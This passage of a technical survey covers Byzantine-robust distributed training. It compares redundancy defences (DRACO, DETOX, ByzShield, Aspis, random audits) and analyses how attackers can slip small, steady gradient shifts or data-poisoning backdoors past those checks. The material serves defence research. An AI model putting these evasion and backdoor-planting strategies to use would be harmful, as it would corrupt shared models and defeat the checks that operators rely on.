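Most theorems for non-convex losses define success as reaching a model x with E‖∇f(x)‖² ≤ ε. Li and colleagues still used such a definition in their 2026 work on compressed communication. The loss f averages over the honest workers' data. If a backdoor responds to a bright square that never appears in those data, the model's outputs on images with the square affect neither f nor its gradient. The 2019 backdoor on MNIST reduced accuracy by less than one percentage point, which shows that a backdoor can interfere very little with ordinary performance.

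A calculation shows how much room the theorems leave. Suppose f is completely flat in the direction that creates the backdoor. In a long run, the momentum theorem makes η proportional to T^(−1/2), and the noise in each honest message then falls like T^(−1/4). If the attacker shifts the server's output by a fixed fraction of that noise at every step, the total movement is of order

$$T \times T^{-1/2} \times T^{-1/4} = T^{1/4}$$

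Increasing T from 10⁴ to 10⁸ makes this distance ten times longer, although the theorem's bound on the average squared gradient becomes 100 times smaller. Both are possible because the gradient along a flat direction is always zero. In a real network, even slight curvature would eventually stop the drift.

SafeguardSGD allows somewhat less movement. Its long window covers about T^(5/8) steps, and in each window the attacker's total error is at most of order δV times the square root of the window length. Over the whole run, the model can move a distance of order T^(3/16) in a flat direction. A record of the entire run, as in the 2018 method for convex losses, would keep this distance constant as T grows, but it would leave the server vulnerable to sudden bursts.

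Karimireddy and colleagues call backdoors "orthogonal" to the attacks they study and an open challenge, particularly when workers hold different data. The experiments on worker momentum, centered clipping and SafeguardSGD discussed above measured ordinary accuracy, not how often a backdoor worked, so they provide no evidence that these defences stop a backdoor built from small repeated shifts, even on iid data.

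Both kinds of defence should make such a backdoor harder to plant. The 2019 attack used z = 0.2, a shift of 0.2σ. With β = 0.9, the attacker would have to reduce this to about 0.05σ to stay equally hard to detect. SafeguardSGD removed ALIE workers with z = 0.3 within 150 steps. If detection time grows like 1/z², a constant shift with z = 0.2 would go undetected for about 340 steps, which is less than the 500-step short window in those experiments. But a backdoor attacker does not have to apply the shift constantly. Once the model gives the desired answer, the attacker can behave honestly and resume the attack only if the backdoor begins to fade.

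## Checking gradients by repeating the computation

The defences above compare gradients that differ even when every worker is honest, so an attacker can hide a small shift in those differences. A server that can choose each worker's training examples can prevent this by giving the same batch to more than one worker. Two honest workers with the same model and batch compute the same gradient, so a mismatch proves that at least one of them is faulty. A shift of 0.01σ is then as easy to detect as a shift of 10σ. However, workers spend part of their time repeating each other's work.

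### Majority votes on the same batch

*DRACO* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2018) divides the workers into groups. Every worker in a group computes the gradient on the same batch, and different groups use different batches. The server takes a majority vote within each group and averages the winning gradients.

Suppose nine workers form three groups, and one worker in group C is Byzantine:

| Group | Messages | Majority |
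|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 | 0.6 |
| B | 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 | 0.9 |
| C | 1.5, 1.5, 0.6 | 1.5 |

The server's average is 1.0, the same as it would be without an attack. In the earlier example, a Byzantine worker succeeded against Krum by sending 0.6, a value an honest worker had also sent. Here the server can detect the attacker when it sends 0.6, because its two partners computed 1.5. But nine workers now compute only as many gradients as three could without the repetition.

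Tolerating any s Byzantine workers requires at least 2s + 1 workers to compute each gradient. Chen and colleagues proved that no scheme can always recover the exact result with fewer. If only 2s workers compute a gradient and they split evenly between two values, either half could be Byzantine.

Without redundancy, n workers can process a batch up to n times as fast as one machine. With 2s + 1 copies of everything, the limit is n/(2s + 1):

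| Workers n | Byzantine s | Copies of each gradient | Largest speed-up over one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 3 | 16.7 |
| 50 | 5 | 11 | 4.5 |
| 500 | 50 | 101 | 5.0 |
| 16 | 7 | 15 | 1.1 |

If 10% of workers are Byzantine, the speed-up stays below five however many workers join.

In return for the repeated computation, the server needs no memory, and the attacker gains nothing by taking over different workers at every step. This is consistent with the lower bounds of Karimireddy and colleagues, which assume that each worker computes its own independent gradient. When workers share a batch, the server can distinguish a real spike in the gradient, which appears in every honest copy, from a fake one, which appears only in a minority of copies.

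DRACO also has a version without separate groups. It arranges the gradients in a circle, and each worker computes 2s + 1 neighbouring gradients and sends one weighted combination of them. With four workers, for example, each computes three of the four gradients, and the server can calculate the total from any two messages. If one worker is Byzantine, the three pairs of messages that exclude it give the same total, while the three pairs that include it give three different wrong totals. For larger numbers of workers, a faster decoding method locates the Byzantine messages.

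Chen and colleagues measured the slowdown when training the image classifier ResNet-152 on 45 workers, five of them Byzantine. Computing gradients took about 21 seconds per step instead of 1.6. Because communication took much longer than computation, the whole step only slowed from 30 to 68 seconds. The extra computation would matter more on a faster network. They tested reversed gradients and constant vectors but not ALIE. The guarantee still covers ALIE because it holds regardless of what the Byzantine workers send.

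### Smaller groups and attackers who choose their targets

*DETOX* (Rajput, Wang and colleagues, 2019) uses fewer copies of each computation, so the attacker may win some votes. The server divides the workers into small random groups, takes a majority vote in each, and applies a robust aggregation rule to the winning gradients. In the paper's experiments, 45 workers formed 15 groups of three, and five workers were Byzantine. A given group has about a 2.9% chance of containing at least two Byzantine workers, enough to win the vote. On average, then, about 2.9% of the winning gradients are Byzantine, compared with 11% of the workers.

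The table gives test accuracy under ALIE.

| Rule | CIFAR-10, alone | CIFAR-10, with DETOX | CIFAR-100, alone | CIFAR-100, with DETOX |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 43.7 | 86.2 | 8.6 | 59.5 |
| Multi-Krum | 45.2 | 80.3 | 17.2 | 43.0 |
| Bulyan | 42.6 | 76.8 | 11.1 | 46.8 |

The comparison somewhat favours DETOX because each of its workers processed 96 images per step, compared with 32 under the plain rules. Tripling the batch reduces the noise that ALIE exploits, even without voting.

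DETOX also draws its groups only once, before training. With these numbers, there is a 60% chance that no group has a Byzantine majority. Otherwise, the attacker controls one or two of the 15 votes for the whole run and can use them for small, steady shifts.

An attacker that knows the groups and can choose which workers to take over does much better. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy (2020) designed *ByzShield* for this case. With 15 workers, they split each batch into 25 parts and arrange them in a 5 × 5 grid. Each worker receives five parts according to a Latin square, a pattern in which every symbol appears once in each row and column. Three such patterns give every part to three workers, as DETOX would, but any two workers share at most one part. Two colluding workers can therefore corrupt only one part in 25, whereas in DETOX they could take over one group in five.

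| Byzantine workers out of 15 | No redundancy | Groups of three | ByzShield |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13% | 20% | 4% |
| 3 | 20% | 20% | 12% |
| 4 | 27% | 40% | 20% |
| 5 | 33% | 40% | 32% |
| 6 | 40% | 60% | 48% |

The table gives the largest share of gradients the attacker can corrupt. Fixed groups never do better than no redundancy here, and often do worse. ByzShield helps with up to five Byzantine workers but is worse than no redundancy with six. In CIFAR-10 tests under ALIE, with three or five Byzantine workers out of 25, its accuracy was on average at least 20% higher than that of DETOX and the plain median.

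### Finding colluders from their disagreements

Repeated computation can also identify the attackers. *Detection and Mitigation of Byzantine Attacks in Distributed Training* (Konstantinidis, Vaswani and Ramamoorthy, 2022) presents Aspis, a method that assigns one part of the batch to each possible set of three workers. The server draws a graph that links two workers if they agree on everything they both computed. Honest workers are all linked to one another, but an attacker that corrupts everything it computes is linked to none of them, so the server can identify it.

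Colluding attackers can avoid this by contradicting only some of the honest workers. Suppose workers 1, 2 and 3 out of seven are Byzantine, and they contradict workers 4, 5 and 6 but always agree with worker 7. The server is left with two groups of four workers, {1, 2, 3, 7} and {4, 5, 6, 7}, each in full agreement. It cannot determine which group is honest, so it falls back on majority votes and a median.

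This strategy limits the damage because the attackers must return correct gradients for any part they share with worker 7. Three Byzantine workers out of 15 can corrupt at most 10 of 455 parts, or 2.2%. But the batch must contain a multiple of 455 examples, and large batches can slow training. A variant called Aspis+ uses fewer parts, reshuffles the assignments at each step and records disagreements over several steps. In experiments with randomly chosen attackers that stayed the same for a while, it found all of them within about five steps.

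### Overlapping data without a vote

In their 2026 work on cyclic gradient coding, Li and colleagues use repeated computation to make honest messages more alike, without comparing copies. The server divides the training data into n parts, and each of the n workers averages the exact gradients of r parts. If β² bounds the average squared difference between one part's gradient and the overall mean, an honest message's expected squared error is at most

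$$\frac{n-r}{r(n-1)}\,\beta^2$$

With 100 workers and r = 5, this is 0.192β². Averaging five independent parts would give 0.2β², so at r = 5 the overlap reduces the error little more than a larger batch would. The error reaches zero only at r = 100, when every worker processes all the data. If 20 of the 100 workers were Byzantine, a majority vote could recover the exact gradient from 41 copies.

The method is therefore most useful when the server can handle a few copies but not 41. In a linear regression test, 20 of 100 workers multiplied their messages by −2, and increasing r lowered the training loss. The attack was crude, so the result provides little evidence of how well the method handles small, steady shifts.

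### Random audits

A server does not have to repeat every gradient. An attacker that needs thousands of steps to do harm risks exposure at each one, so occasional checks can be enough. Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues (2021), in *Secure Distributed Training at Scale*, built a protocol on this idea for training on public data. It has no central server, and the workers combine their gradients themselves:

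1. A public random seed determines each worker's batch, so anyone can recompute any gradient.
2. Each worker computes its gradient and broadcasts a hash of it, a short fingerprint that commits the worker to that exact vector.
3. The workers cut their gradients into slices, and each worker combines one slice from everyone using centered clipping.
4. The workers jointly draw a random number, which selects m validators and one target for each.
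5. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of computing its own for the next step. If the hashes differ, it accuses the target.
6. Everyone repeats the disputed calculation. The workers ban the target if the accusation is correct and the accuser if it is false.

A worker must commit to its gradient before it can know whether it will be audited. To keep the random draw for audits fair, all workers commit to secret random strings before anyone reveals one, then combine the strings.

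A worker could also cheat when combining its slice. The others detect this by projecting the clipped differences from the result onto a random direction and checking that the projections add up to zero. If only one worker can see a violation, such as missing data, it can remove the offender but must leave too. A Byzantine minority that abuses this option loses one of its own workers for every honest worker it removes, so its share shrinks.

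### The chance of escaping

If q of n workers are Byzantine, an audit exposes a particular cheating worker at a given step with probability

$$p = \frac{m}{n}\cdot\frac{n-q}{n-1}$$

The first factor is the chance of being a target, and the second is the chance that the validator is honest. A Byzantine validator would simply approve the gradient. If the numbers stay the same, a worker that cheats at T steps escapes with probability (1 − p)^T. For 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine:

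| Steps with cheating, T | One validator | Two validators |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 68% | 46% |
| 50 | 15% | 2% |
| 100 | 2% | 0.04% |
| 280 | 0.002% | about 1 in 3 billion |

At z = 0.3, a statistical test on one coordinate takes about 280 steps to identify an ALIE worker. A smaller shift takes longer to detect this way, so it can do more total damage before the server notices it. It doesn't delay detection by exact audits, because any change to the gradient changes its hash, so under audits a smaller shift does less total damage. Cheating only occasionally doesn't help the attacker either, since the expected number of dishonest steps before a ban is 1/p (about 27 with one validator) however they are spread out.

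Audits limit how many steps an attacker can corrupt, so the attacker's best option is a strong, short attack. The protocol therefore also uses clipping, which limits the harm at each step.

This combination gives a better convergence guarantee than worker momentum for long runs. Without constants, the number of steps needed to reach a gradient of length ε is of order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n\varepsilon^4} + \frac{1}{\varepsilon^2}\left(1 + \frac{\delta\,\sigma^2 n^2}{m}\right)$$

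The part containing δ is what the attack adds, and it grows more slowly than the ordinary noise term, σ²/(nε⁴), as ε shrinks. With the same 16 workers, two validators, σ = 1 and ε = 0.01, it adds about 9% to the noise term. The corresponding factor for worker momentum is eight. The theorem assumes that the same workers stay Byzantine and that the noise is not too heavy-tailed. An attacker that can keep taking over new machines gets new chances with each one.

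### Audits in experiments

Gorbunov and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine. The attackers behaved honestly for 1,000 steps, then cheated at every step until the others banned them. The bans usually took no more than 150 steps. With one validator, removing all seven should take about 37 steps on average, by the formula above adjusted as each attacker leaves.

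With strong clipping, one validator was enough against every attack except ALIE, which required two. Strong clipping makes the result behave more like a geometric median, and ALIE is effective against medians. The model quickly returned to its pre-attack accuracy. Two validators out of 16 use one eighth of the computation, whereas a majority vote that tolerates seven Byzantine workers would need 15 copies of every gradient. When only three workers were Byzantine, or when seven attacked only every tenth step, one validator was enough against all the attacks, including ALIE.

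They also trained the language model ALBERT-large on 16 machines, again with seven attackers, and it recovered from the attacks they tried. In a larger test with 64 machines, 31 of them malicious, they used four validators and removed every attacker within 100 to 150 steps. They left ALIE and IPM out of these language-model tests because the attackers would have needed an extra round of communication at every step to average everyone's gradients. The original ALIE needs only the attacker's own gradients, so fast connections between the attacker's machines might be enough to run it.

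### Training open to volunteers

Audits are especially relevant to projects in which strangers contribute computing power. In *Distributed Deep Learning in Open Collaborations*, Diskin, Bukhtiyarov and colleagues (2021) developed software for such projects and used it to train ALBERT and an image model. They included an authentication protocol, but authentication can establish who sent a gradient, not whether it is correct.

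Gorbunov and colleagues therefore do not count a new worker's gradients until randomly chosen validators have approved enough of them. An attacker who returns under a new name must do a lot of computation before its gradients count again.

Gorbunov and colleagues left ALIE out of their language-model tests, and the language-model tests of SENTINEL used a version of ALIE without its steady shift. It is not known how well either system would withstand such a shift.

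### Where repeated computation falls short

Banning an attacker after an audit catches it does not undo the damage it has done. With two validators, a single Byzantine worker among 16 has a 26% chance of taking ten dishonest steps without being caught. Clipping limits the damage it can do in that time, but an attack in the last few steps of training leaves the model no time to recover. The workers could audit the final steps more heavily or go back to an earlier copy of the model.

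Exact comparison also requires honest machines to produce identical numbers. Computers round the result of each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. Different processors or software versions may add the same numbers in a different order. Even a tiny difference in the result changes the hash, so two honest workers could accuse each other. Workers must also use a shared seed for random choices such as image cropping.

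In the main ALBERT experiments, every machine had the same type of graphics processor. Konstantinidis and Ramamoorthy likewise made sure that honest workers returned identical gradients, and suggested grouping nearly equal gradients if rounding became a problem. But if the server tolerates differences of up to 0.001σ, the attacker can apply a constant shift of that size without ever failing an audit. On the quadratic loss, the lasting error would be 90,000 times smaller than with a shift of 0.3σ.

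Recomputing a gradient confirms that it matches the assigned data, but not that the data are safe. If the shared dataset contains examples that plant a backdoor, honest workers will reproduce the harmful gradients exactly.

These checks cannot be used when each worker's data are private, because nobody else can recompute its gradients. Rajput and colleagues acknowledge that DETOX requires the server to own the data, and Konstantinidis and colleagues say their methods do not apply to federated learning. A server in that setting has to rely on statistical defences such as worker momentum.
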